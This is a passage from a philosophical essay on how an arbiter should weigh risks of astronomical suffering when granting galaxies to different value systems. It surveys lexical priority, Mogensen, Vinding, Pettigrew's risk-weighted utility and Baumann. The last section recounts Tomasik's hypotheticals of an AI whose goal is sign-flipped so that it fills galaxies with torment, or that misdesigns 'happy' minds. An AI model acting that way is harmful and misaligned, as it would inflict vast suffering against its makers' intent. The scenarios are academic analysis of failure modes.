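The art collectors and the suffering-focused view now pass, because giving them their shares is less risky than leaving those shares unused. The other three fail. If the risk of leaving a share unused rose to 200 in a million, the classical utilitarians would pass too. Under this rule, the arbiter should therefore admit more value systems as the risk of leaving a share unused rises.

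Under absolute priority for suffering, an arbiter who had to award a single share would give it to the suffering-focused view, whereas maximin produced a five-way tie.

Nick Bostrom's maxipok principle has a similar structure. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains, the principle is that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it even for people who think the long-term future matters most, on the grounds that many other projects have an expected value that rivals that of reducing existential risk. The same criticism applies more strongly to an absolute rule. In the table, the humanists could promise a thousand times as much happiness as anyone else without changing the arbiter's decision. Happiness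 would matter only when probabilities were exactly tied, which almost never happens.

An arbiter must also choose whether to minimise the *probability* of astronomical suffering or the *expected amount* of it. Suppose one option has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of creating 10²⁵ tormented minds and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating 10²⁰. The expected numbers are 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁷. An arbiter who minimises the probability would choose the first option, even though its expected number of victims is 100 times larger. Someone who cares about the victims would probably prefer to minimise the expected number.

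Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that risk is a problem for lexical views in general. If the absolute priority applies to every risk, however small, it becomes absurdly demanding. A person who must never risk killing an innocent could not go near anybody. If the priority applies only when the harm is certain, it becomes irrelevant, because hardly any harm is certain. A compromise that ignores risks below some limit can permit two actions separately but forbid them together. Suppose the arbiter tolerates a risk of up to 15 in a million, and each of two shares for the art collectors carries a risk of 10 in a million. The arbiter could allow either share alone but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 20 in a million.

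Minimising the probability of disaster avoids the last two problems, because it applies to uncertain harms and needs no limit. But an arbiter who follows it would give up every happy life in the galaxy to reduce the risk of disaster by one in a trillion, so the arguments for absolute priority have to be very strong.

### Mogensen's argument from slightly bad lives

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives what may be the best argument for this kind of priority, though he does not endorse its conclusion. He shows that a few plausible claims about populations imply that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness in other people can make up for it.

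The argument concerns whole lives, some of them good and some of them not worth living. It has two main premises.

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad, meaning that they fall just short of being worth living.
- However many good lives someone adds to the world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse overall, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

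Many people would accept both claims. Anyone who rejects the one about tortured lives must accept that ten billion people in lifelong agony could be no worse, or at least not clearly worse, than a large enough number of people whose lives are a little disappointing. Rejecting the one about good lives means accepting that some lives are so wonderful that they justify any number of others that are not worth living.

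Mogensen adds three assumptions about how to compare populations. Any two populations are comparable (*completeness*). If population X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (*transitivity*). Adding the same people to both populations never changes how they compare (*separability*).

The proof first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, given the premise that ten billion are. Suppose a single tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then, by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10¹⁶ slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million.

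Suppose we add any number of wonderful lives to the existing world. According to the premise about good lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives that, if added too, would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so replacing them with it makes the result worse still. Adding one tortured life therefore makes the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it.

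In the arbiter's terms, a galaxy with 10³⁵ blissful inhabitants and one tortured inhabitant would be worse than an empty galaxy.

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of this conclusion is that it appears to make extinction desirable. If humanity has a long future, somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life, so it would apparently be better if nobody else ever existed. Most people find that very hard to accept, and many of them will take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

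It is surprisingly hard to find a premise that is easy to give up. Mogensen cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Without separability, whether it is good to have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Giving up completeness is more plausible but achieves little, because the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is beyond compensation. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's chance of living one would have to be less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

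The remaining options are to reject one of the two main premises. Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, can reject the one about tortured lives and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. People who reject the premise about good lives can give absolute priority to something good. On one such view, the deep and important parts of a life, such as autonomy or meaning, take priority over its more trivial pleasures and pains. A life that is good enough in the important respects could then outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. This view still gives something absolute priority, so it is unlikely to attract anyone who objects to absolute priorities in general.

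In *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering replies to the objection about extinction that Mogensen's conclusion compares tortured lives only with good ones. The conclusion leaves open how bad murder or the violation of rights might be, so someone could accept it and still think that killing everybody would be terrible. Human extinction might also lead to more suffering, for example among wild animals that people would otherwise have helped. And if everyone freely decided not to have children, it is less obvious that extinction would be bad at all.

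These replies make the conclusion easier to accept where people already exist, but they do little to protect the arbiter's applicants. Leaving a distant galaxy empty kills nobody, and it violates rights only if the applicants already had a right to the galaxy. Most of the reasons for thinking extinction is worse than an empty world therefore do not apply.

Still, Mogensen's conclusion only ranks outcomes. Like Vinding's example of the person being tortured in a house, it doesn't settle how much a very small chance of suffering should count. Mogensen sets this problem aside and cites several recent attempts to solve it. The worst-case argument works only if one of these attempts succeeds and is strict enough to exclude people over very small risks.

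### Vinding's appeal to the sufferer's own judgement

Philosophers often test these ideas with "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a story by Ursula K. Le Guin about a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Some citizens leave when they learn the truth, and many readers sympathise. Mogensen thinks they sympathise because they believe it is wrong to use a child in this way. If the child lived in a far-off country and rescuing her happened to require destroying the city's happiness, Mogensen would not feel the same. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that asking about destruction distorts the test, and that it would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child in the first place. Vinding reports that many people's answer to that question is a clear no. The question is also much closer to the arbiter's question about an empty share.

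The centre adds that the child in Omelas is far from the worst case. Vinding's own argument relies on much worse suffering, which the sufferer judges nothing good could outweigh and cannot consent to however hard they try. Both conditions need to hold only for a brief moment.

One of Vinding's examples is the pilot Dax Cowart. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. He repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for months. He later became a lawyer, married and described his life as happy. He still thought that the doctors should have let him die and that no happiness could make up for what he had gone through. The example is powerful because he held this view long after he had recovered, so pain or despair cannot explain it.

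With his principle, Vinding essentially refuses to tell someone like Cowart that he is wrong. But Cowart was judging whether later happiness could compensate *him*, while the arbiter has to decide whether one person's suffering can rule out happiness for others. To extend the point, Vinding uses a principle from the philosopher Derek Parfit that benefits to some people cannot compensate for harms to others. That is a large step, and Vinding acknowledges that Parfit himself believed some people's good lives could make up for other people's bad ones.

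Another difficulty is that a person in extraordinary bliss might judge that it outweighs any suffering. This judgement and the sufferer's cannot both be right. Vinding doubts that such bliss exists, but even if it does, he would side with whoever is worst off. Many people share that sympathy, but relying on it means that the sufferer's judgement settles the matter only for someone who has already decided that suffering should have priority.

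The most serious objection is to where Vinding draws the line. He accepts that a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any length of intense suffering that is just bearable. He also thinks it would be better for the person you love most to stop existing painlessly than to live on if that meant one such experience. Cowart might have agreed, but many people have been through pain they found unbearable at the time and are glad to be alive. Vinding's principle gives the judgement they made during the worst moment priority over the one they have held ever since.

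Vinding replies that the line is less important in practice. Intense suffering tends to become unbearable if it lasts long enough, and nobody can tell from outside exactly when that happens, so it is sensible to stay well away from both. This is good practical advice, but it does not make the theoretical claim about the split second more plausible.

Even Vinding wants to reduce unbearable suffering as much as possible *in expectation*, and does not propose a veto on risk. An arbiter who agreed with him about Cowart would therefore still grant a share to anyone expected to cause less of this suffering than an empty galaxy would.

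## How many value systems fail when suffering is weighted heavily but not absolutely?

An arbiter who gives suffering a finite weight can accept some risk of disaster if a value system offers enough good in return. Fewer value systems offer enough as the weight increases, and we can calculate the weight at which each of the five fails.

### The break-even weight

Let *p* be the chance that a share ends in disaster, *G* the good it produces if all goes well, and *S* the suffering that a disaster would contain. With a suffering weight of *w*, the expected value of granting the share is

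(1 − *p*)*G* − *wpS*.

Refusing the share is worth 0, as long as it then stays unused. So the arbiter should grant it only if

*w* < (1 − *p*)*G* / (*pS*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even weight*. In the running example *G* and *S* are both 1, so the break-even weight equals the odds against disaster. The humanists have 999 chances of success for every chance of disaster, so they pass at any weight below 999.

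These weights are easier to judge as amounts of time, if the happiness and the suffering are equally intense.

| Value system | Chance of disaster | Break-even weight | Happiness needed to make up for one day of suffering at that weight |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Retributive order | 1 in 10 | 9 | 9 days |
| Common-sense humanism | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2.7 years |
| Classical utilitarianism | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 27 years |
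| Collectors of inanimate art | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 270 years |
| Suffering-focused view | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 2,700 years |

The number of failures rises slowly with the weight.

| Suffering weight | Value systems that fail |
|---:|---|
| 1 | None |
| 100 | Retributive order |
| 2,000 | Retributive order and humanism |
| 50,000 | Retributive order, humanism and utilitarianism |
| 10,000,000 | All five |

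At a weight of 2,000, for example, the humanists' share is worth 0.999 − 2, or about −1, while the utilitarians' share is still worth about 0.8. Anyone whose weight lies between 9 and 999 would exclude retributive order and no other value system, though people at the two ends of that range disagree greatly about suffering. To exclude all five, the arbiter has to believe that 2,700 years of happiness could not make up for one day of suffering. Vinding would accept that about unbearable suffering, but few people who give suffering extra weight mean anything so extreme.

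The break-even weight also depends on the sizes of success and disaster. An arbiter with a weight of 1 who thinks a disaster would contain 2,000 times as much suffering as a success contains good will exclude retributive order and humanism, as would someone with a weight of 2,000 who thinks the two are equal in size. An arbiter can therefore reach severe conclusions without an unusual moral view, just by being pessimistic about how bad disasters would be. Optimism has the opposite effect. If a success contained 1,000 times as much good as a disaster contained suffering, humanism would pass at any weight below 999,000.

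The results depend heavily on *G*. For example, an arbiter who sees no value in uninhabited galaxies of sculpture would set the art collectors' *G* to 0. The art collectors would then fail at any weight above zero, even though only one value system in the table is safer.

Uncertainty about *p* makes the arbiter stricter than one might expect. Suppose the arbiter equally trusts two advisers, one who puts the humanists' chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and another who puts it at 1 in 10,000. The corresponding break-even weights are 99 and 9,999. Expected value requires averaging the probabilities, which gives about 1 in 200 and a break-even weight of 197. Averaging the weights instead would give about 5,000. The more worried adviser has most of the influence because the other's estimate adds very little to the average probability.

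All of this assumes that a refused share carries no risk of disaster. If it carries a risk *q*, the arbiter should replace *p* in the denominator with *p* − *q*, the risk that granting the share adds. A value system that is safer than leaving the share unused then passes at every weight.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A suffering weight makes a disaster count for more because of the suffering in it. An arbiter could instead give a disaster extra weight because it is the worst possible outcome. The disaster would then count for more than its probability would suggest, even if a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness.

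The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind, *risk-weighted expected utility*, building on work by John Quiggin. (The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is.) *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, applies the theory to the future of humanity. An earlier draft, Pettigrew (2022), introduces the theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but choosing the first seems sensible.

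To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of an option, list its outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst one. Then, for each step up the list, add the improvement in utility multiplied by a number that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ *u*₃ and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the total is

*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

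The *risk function* *R* represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. It increases continuously from *R*(0) = 0 to *R*(1) = 1. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only about 35%, so Sheila's gamble is worth about 35 species and she takes the certain 49. As the exponent rises, any improvement that is less than certain counts for less, and maximin is the limiting case.

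The main evidence for the theory comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) describes it as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
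| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B guarantees a million, and C to D, because both are unlikely to pay out and C has the bigger prize. Expected utility is inconsistent with holding both preferences. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so only the last 11 tickets should matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences because A's worst outcome, getting nothing, is worse than B's, while C and D have the same worst outcome.

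### Pettigrew's two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent human extinction, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew considers four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. In the long miserable one, the same number live in unremitting pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The middling future covers everything from a long mediocre history to a shorter happy one. In the fourth, humanity dies out within a century. Pettigrew measures utility in years of extremely happy human life and assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, which amounts to giving suffering a weight of 1.

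The last two columns of the table show how much each future contributes to the value of doing nothing, first under expected utility and then with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Expected utility | Risk-weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 150 |
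| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |
| Total (approximate) | | | 10¹⁴ | −10¹² |

Under expected utility, the long happy future dominates the total because it is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Risk aversion makes the total negative, mostly by reducing the weight on the long happy future. That weight becomes the probability to the power 1.5, or about 3 in 100 million, which is roughly 300 times smaller than under expected utility. The weight on the long miserable future rises by only half, to 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 in 10 million.

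Each donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures adjust in proportion. Pettigrew describes this change as one in ten thousand, but the formulas use 1 in 100,000. Under expected utility, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. With the exponent of 1.5, the same gift makes things worse by about nine million such years, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation makes them better by the same amount. The ranking of the two charities reverses at an exponent of about 1.4. A person with that exponent would rather see 38 new species for certain than take a 50% chance of seeing 100, which is not an unusual preference.

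Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to *longtermism* rather than as advice to donors. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. He expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions behind the argument because of what they imply, and he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

For exponents of 1.5 or more, the ranking doesn't depend on the initial probability of extinction or on how much a donation achieves. But it is very sensitive to some other numbers. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable as its pleasure alone. It also wins if the probability of the long miserable future is below about 4 in 100 million instead of 10 in 100 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability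 to within a factor of two or three. A more risk-averse donor would need bigger changes to prefer the Happy Future Fund. At an exponent of 1.6, the achievements would have to multiply the value of the long happy future by more than eight.

### Why the arbiter's five shares survive the same test

The same degree of risk aversion would exclude none of the arbiter's applicants. With *R*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ, a share worth +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −1 otherwise has a positive value if (1 − *p*)ᵏ is more than a half. Retributive order, the riskiest of the five, passes because 0.9^1.5 is about 0.85. It would fail only if the exponent rose to 6.6, and the humanists would fail only if it rose to nearly 700.

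Exponents like these are far above what Buchak considers reasonable. According to Mogensen, she suggests that caring five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. That weighting makes *R*(1/2) equal to 1/6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. All five value systems still pass at that exponent.

The two examples give such different results because of the probability of the best outcome, not the worst. The arbiter's applicants will probably succeed, whereas Pettigrew's long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and risk aversion discounts unlikely good outcomes much more heavily than likely ones. Suppose the humanists have a 5 in 1,000 chance of a wonderful future worth +1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster worth −1, and otherwise get something close to 0. Their share has an expected value of 0.004, but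 with an exponent of 1.5 its value falls to about −0.001, so the arbiter refuses it even though success is five times as likely as disaster.

This makes the arbiter's table look generous. If Forethought is right that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, every value system may be unlikely to succeed, and a moderately risk-averse arbiter might exclude many of them without giving suffering any extra weight.

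### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should act as if they did, because their choice affects other people.

In the 2022 draft, the leader of a group of roped hikers has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope, with no time to consult them. All eight hikers agree on how good the summit would be, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is, but five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so everyone would then have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

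Buchak defends a stricter principle, that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because one cautious person in a million could then block a decision that suits everyone else. A government may build nuclear power stations, for example, even though some reasonable citizens think the danger outweighs the benefits.

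*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) explains the hikers' case differently. The leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. It also explains why nobody objects to a raffle ticket as a present, since the ticket cannot hurt the recipient, even if they might have preferred the same value in cash. To get the raffle right, Pettigrew has to limit his principle to choices that might cause harm, whereas the consent explanation needs no such exception.

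Both replies to Pettigrew use a variation on Allais's lottery. In Mogensen's version, Afryea and Beom-seok have the preferences Allais described. One policy gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok, and the other gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same prizes and differ only in who gets which. On ticket 95, for instance, one person gets $5 million and the other gets $1 million under either policy.

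Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is, and not about who benefits, should therefore be indifferent between the policies, but someone who respects Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk should choose the first. Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's attitudes to risk must be based on something other than the pursuit of good outcomes. This is a problem for Pettigrew, because the argument for longtermism he wants to challenge relies entirely on good outcomes.

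Pettigrew has replied that pursuing good outcomes does not settle which risk function to use, so a decision-maker has to justify only that choice to the people it affects. Mogensen objects that if only good outcomes matter, nothing requires the decision-maker to favour one reasonable risk function over another. He adds that if the people affected are owed a justification, it would be strange to choose the policy that neither Afryea nor Beom-seok wanted and then tell them that their shared attitude to risk had been respected.

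Future people raise a further difficulty, because today's choices affect who will exist. A person's risk-weighted expected welfare depends on how well off they would be in every possible outcome. Mogensen argues that it is undefined for someone who exists in only some outcomes, so it can't be added up across people. He tries evaluating each possible population separately and then combining the results. In one example, adding a single person whose life would be worth living lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. The method is flawed, because the addition leaves no one worse off.

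Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent who could have a child now or in ten years. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other.

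The arbiter would face the same puzzle, since almost none of a share's inhabitants exist yet and the arbiter's decision determines which ones ever will. It seems better for the arbiter to defend a single attitude to risk on its merits than to try to derive one from the inhabitants' own attitudes.

### Avoiding risk and avoiding suffering can conflict

Even a very risk-averse donor might not choose the Quiet End Foundation if there were other options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever the donor's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a long miserable future is better achieved by making middling or happy futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. They suggest working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since some people would go on having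 children. Violent means, such as a war with new weapons, could make a miserable future more likely for the survivors.

They also give an example in which risk aversion leads away from preventing suffering. Two planets are inhabited, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that both civilisations become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, each worth 100. With *R*(*x*) = *x*², the gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather die out.

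Humanity can die out now or wait. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that it will develop the technology to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. Waiting therefore halves the chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia, from 30% to 15%, but it also halves the chance of a utopia. The risk-weighted value of waiting is −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out now, so the risk-averse choice is to die out now and not intervene on the other planet.

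A suffering weight gives a more sensible answer. Anyone with a weight *w* above 7/3 would reject the gamble on a single planet, because its value, 70 − 30*w*, is then negative. Dying out at once is also worth 70 − 30*w*, and waiting is worth half that, or 35 − 15*w*. Waiting is therefore better whenever these values are negative, so everyone who thinks the gamble is too dangerous to take also thinks it is worth waiting for a chance to prevent it elsewhere.

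An arbiter worried about victims therefore has a good reason to use a suffering weight instead of a risk function. Risk aversion can be sensible for Sheila, who bears all the gains and losses herself, but it is harder to see why the inhabitants of a dystopia should count for less or more depending on what else might have happened.

### How much expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes?

An arbiter who weights suffering heavily but not absolutely still needs to know where the expected suffering comes from. If most of it comes from a few extreme possibilities, looking mainly at worst cases is a reasonable shortcut, even for someone who rejects maximin.

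Tobias Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* suggests several ways to measure how concentrated expected suffering is in the worst futures. One is to rank all possible futures from worst to best and calculate how much of the expected suffering lies in the worst 1%, 5% or 10% by probability. Extreme outcomes might count as dominant if the worst 1% contain more than half of it, or the worst 5% more than 80%. Another measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 if nearly all the suffering is in a tiny group of futures. Baumann suggests a threshold of about 0.75. For comparison, estimates for global income lie between 0.61 and 0.68.

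How many value systems fail depends on how much suffering varies between futures. Baumann finds it plausible that the amount of suffering is a product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and which values they hold. Multiplying many such factors gives a *lognormal distribution*, whose spread depends on a parameter σ. A future one standard deviation worse than the median contains about 2.7 times as much suffering if σ is 1, about 7 times as much if σ is 2, and about 20 times as much if σ is 3.

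| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

With σ at 2, extreme outcomes dominate by the Gini coefficient but not by the other two tests. So people could agree completely about the future and still disagree about whether worst cases dominate it. Nobody has measured σ for future suffering, and the difference between a σ of 1 and a σ of 3 is enormous.

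Baumann uses wars and crime to help judge how much to focus on the worst cases. War deaths are heavily concentrated in the worst wars, so it is plausible to focus on preventing those. Crime is a less clear case, and police forces spend a lot, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes. Future suffering could be even more concentrated in the worst cases, because most futures probably contain very little suffering compared with what is physically possible. But Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out large-scale threats, which are among the best-understood routes to the worst outcomes. He concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should devote a significant fraction of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

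Some of the apparent concentration may also be irrelevant to any decision. Uncertainty about the size of the universe could by itself put most expected suffering into a few possibilities, because a far larger universe may contain far more suffering. But this uncertainty gives the arbiter no reason to prefer one applicant to another. Baumann therefore suggests comparing states of the world that people might influence, such as how powerful different values become.

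In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding warns against concluding too much from a high concentration of suffering in the worst futures. The richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were about three million people who had made their money in many different ways. In a large collection of American English texts, just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used, but 135 separate dangers would be a lot to guard against. The worst 1% of futures could be just as varied, and a broad effort that slightly reduces many risks might prevent more suffering than a narrow one aimed at the very worst.

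The worst futures also need not all come from the same value system. War, indifference to digital minds and threats that are carried out could ruin a share under almost any value system. If the arbiter's invented probabilities were right, refusing retributive order alone would remove 99% of the expected disasters among the five. But Vinding points out that the worst sources of future suffering may not be the ones people worry about most. An arbiter who underestimated the humanists' chance of disaster by a factor of 100 would refuse retributive order but give a galaxy to someone just as dangerous.

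## Does one's own value system pass the test?

In the arbiter's table, the suffering-focused view is the safest of the five, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster. Nobody knows the real figure, and people who hold the view have given some of the best reasons to expect a higher one. Suppose the arbiter holds this view too, and wants above all to prevent suffering.

This arbiter has little to gain from a share. In the running example, every successful share is worth +1. But if suffering is all that counts, a galaxy run perfectly by suffering-focused people is no better than an empty one, since neither contains any suffering. The arbiter would be accepting a small chance of disaster in return for nothing, and the break-even weight would fall from 999,999 to zero. Taking the share makes sense only if there is suffering to prevent, either because the galaxy would not otherwise stay empty or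 because its resources could reduce suffering elsewhere.

### Goals that end up inverted

Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes two ways an attempt to do good with a powerful AI could end in misery. In one, which he calls SignFlip, the AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips a sign in its memory, so it maximises −V instead. The AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, because that is what minimising human values involves, and a more exact description of those values makes the result worse.

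Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and he worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016, John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email made to look like it came from Google. Charles Delavan, on the campaign's IT staff, replied to an aide that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The aide followed the advice and gave the attackers access to the account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

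In the other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI gets the idea of a happy mind slightly wrong and creates beings with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip, because the suffering would be an accident rather than the goal, but these minds could still fill galaxies.

In both cases, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could backfire. If SignFlip happened in a world that had learned to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too. MisconfiguredMinds might be worse for someone who cares about animals because animal minds could take less computing power to run. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power for one human might support 28 cows. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth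 as much as a person, so by their standards a universe of miserable cows would be worse than one of miserable humans.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

SignFlip is especially bad for people who want to minimise something already rare. Let 1 be the largest amount of suffering that could exist in the reachable universe, and let *d* be the amount expected by default. For illustration, Tomasik sets *d* at one millionth.

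Suppose that people who oppose suffering build an AI to eliminate it. If the AI works, suffering falls to 0. If its goal ends up inverted, which has probability *q*, suffering rises to 1. The expected amount of suffering is therefore

(1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × 1 = *q*.

Without the AI, it would have been *d*. The attempt therefore does more harm than good if *q* is greater than *d*, which here is one in a million, because success can remove only the millionth that would have existed anyway, while failure can add almost everything else.

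Suppose that someone wants to maximise paperclips, and that the universe would by default contain a millionth of the paperclips it could. An AI that works raises this fraction to 1. An inverted one lowers it to 0, which destroys only the few paperclips there would have been. If the chance of inversion is *q*, the expected fraction is 1 − *q*, which beats the default unless *q* is above 999,999 in a million.

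Inverting a goal that counts only happiness, like inverting the goal of making paperclips, would not produce torment. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for strict "positive utilitarianism", a view on which suffering doesn't matter. Classical utilitarians care about suffering too, so inverting their goal would produce the same torment as inverting a suffering-focused person's goal. However, classical utilitarians have much more to gain if things go well.

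A suffering weight, *w*, connects these cases. Suppose the greatest possible amount of happiness is also 1, and success brings all of it and no suffering. Success is then worth 1, inversion is worth −*w*, and the default is worth −*wd* if we ignore the little happiness it contains. The attempt is worth making if

*q* < (1 + *wd*) / (1 + *w*).

| Suffering weight | Largest acceptable chance of inversion |
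|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| No amount of happiness can make up for suffering | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The more a person cares about suffering relative to happiness, the more reliable their own plans have to be before they can approve of them.

### How much does the calculation prove?

Tomasik calls this argument simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that such concern is quite beneficial among people who can research these puzzles further, but he is less sure about trying to build it explicitly into an AI.

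The result depends entirely on a made-up number. If the default future contained a thousandth of all possible suffering instead of a millionth, the acceptable chance of inversion would rise to 1 in 1,000. The default could also be higher than human behaviour alone would suggest. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that a civilisation can prevent vast suffering as well as cause it, especially if alien civilisations would otherwise cause it. If aliens would cause a hundred times as much suffering in the reachable universe as humans, *d* would rise from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, and so would the acceptable chance of inversion. But we may be alone in our part of the universe, and the centre thinks humanity will probably cause more suffering than it prevents.

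The calculation also compares opposing suffering with having no concern about it, but the arbiter's other applicants are not so indifferent. Humanists hate torture, so torture is a large part of what an AI would produce if it inverted their values. Yudkowsky (2017) makes the general point in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI that maximises V is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that maximises −V. Most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill everyone, whereas a fate worse than death requires a system that specifically picks out very bad outcomes. On this argument, the sculpture collectors look safest, because an AI that minimised sculpture would have no reason to hurt anyone.

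MisconfiguredMinds gives a different ranking. Someone who only wants to prevent suffering has no reason to fill galaxies with happy creatures, and so can't get the creatures' design wrong. Classical and positive utilitarians probably would try to do this. Tomasik concludes that the safest view depends on the kind of accident.

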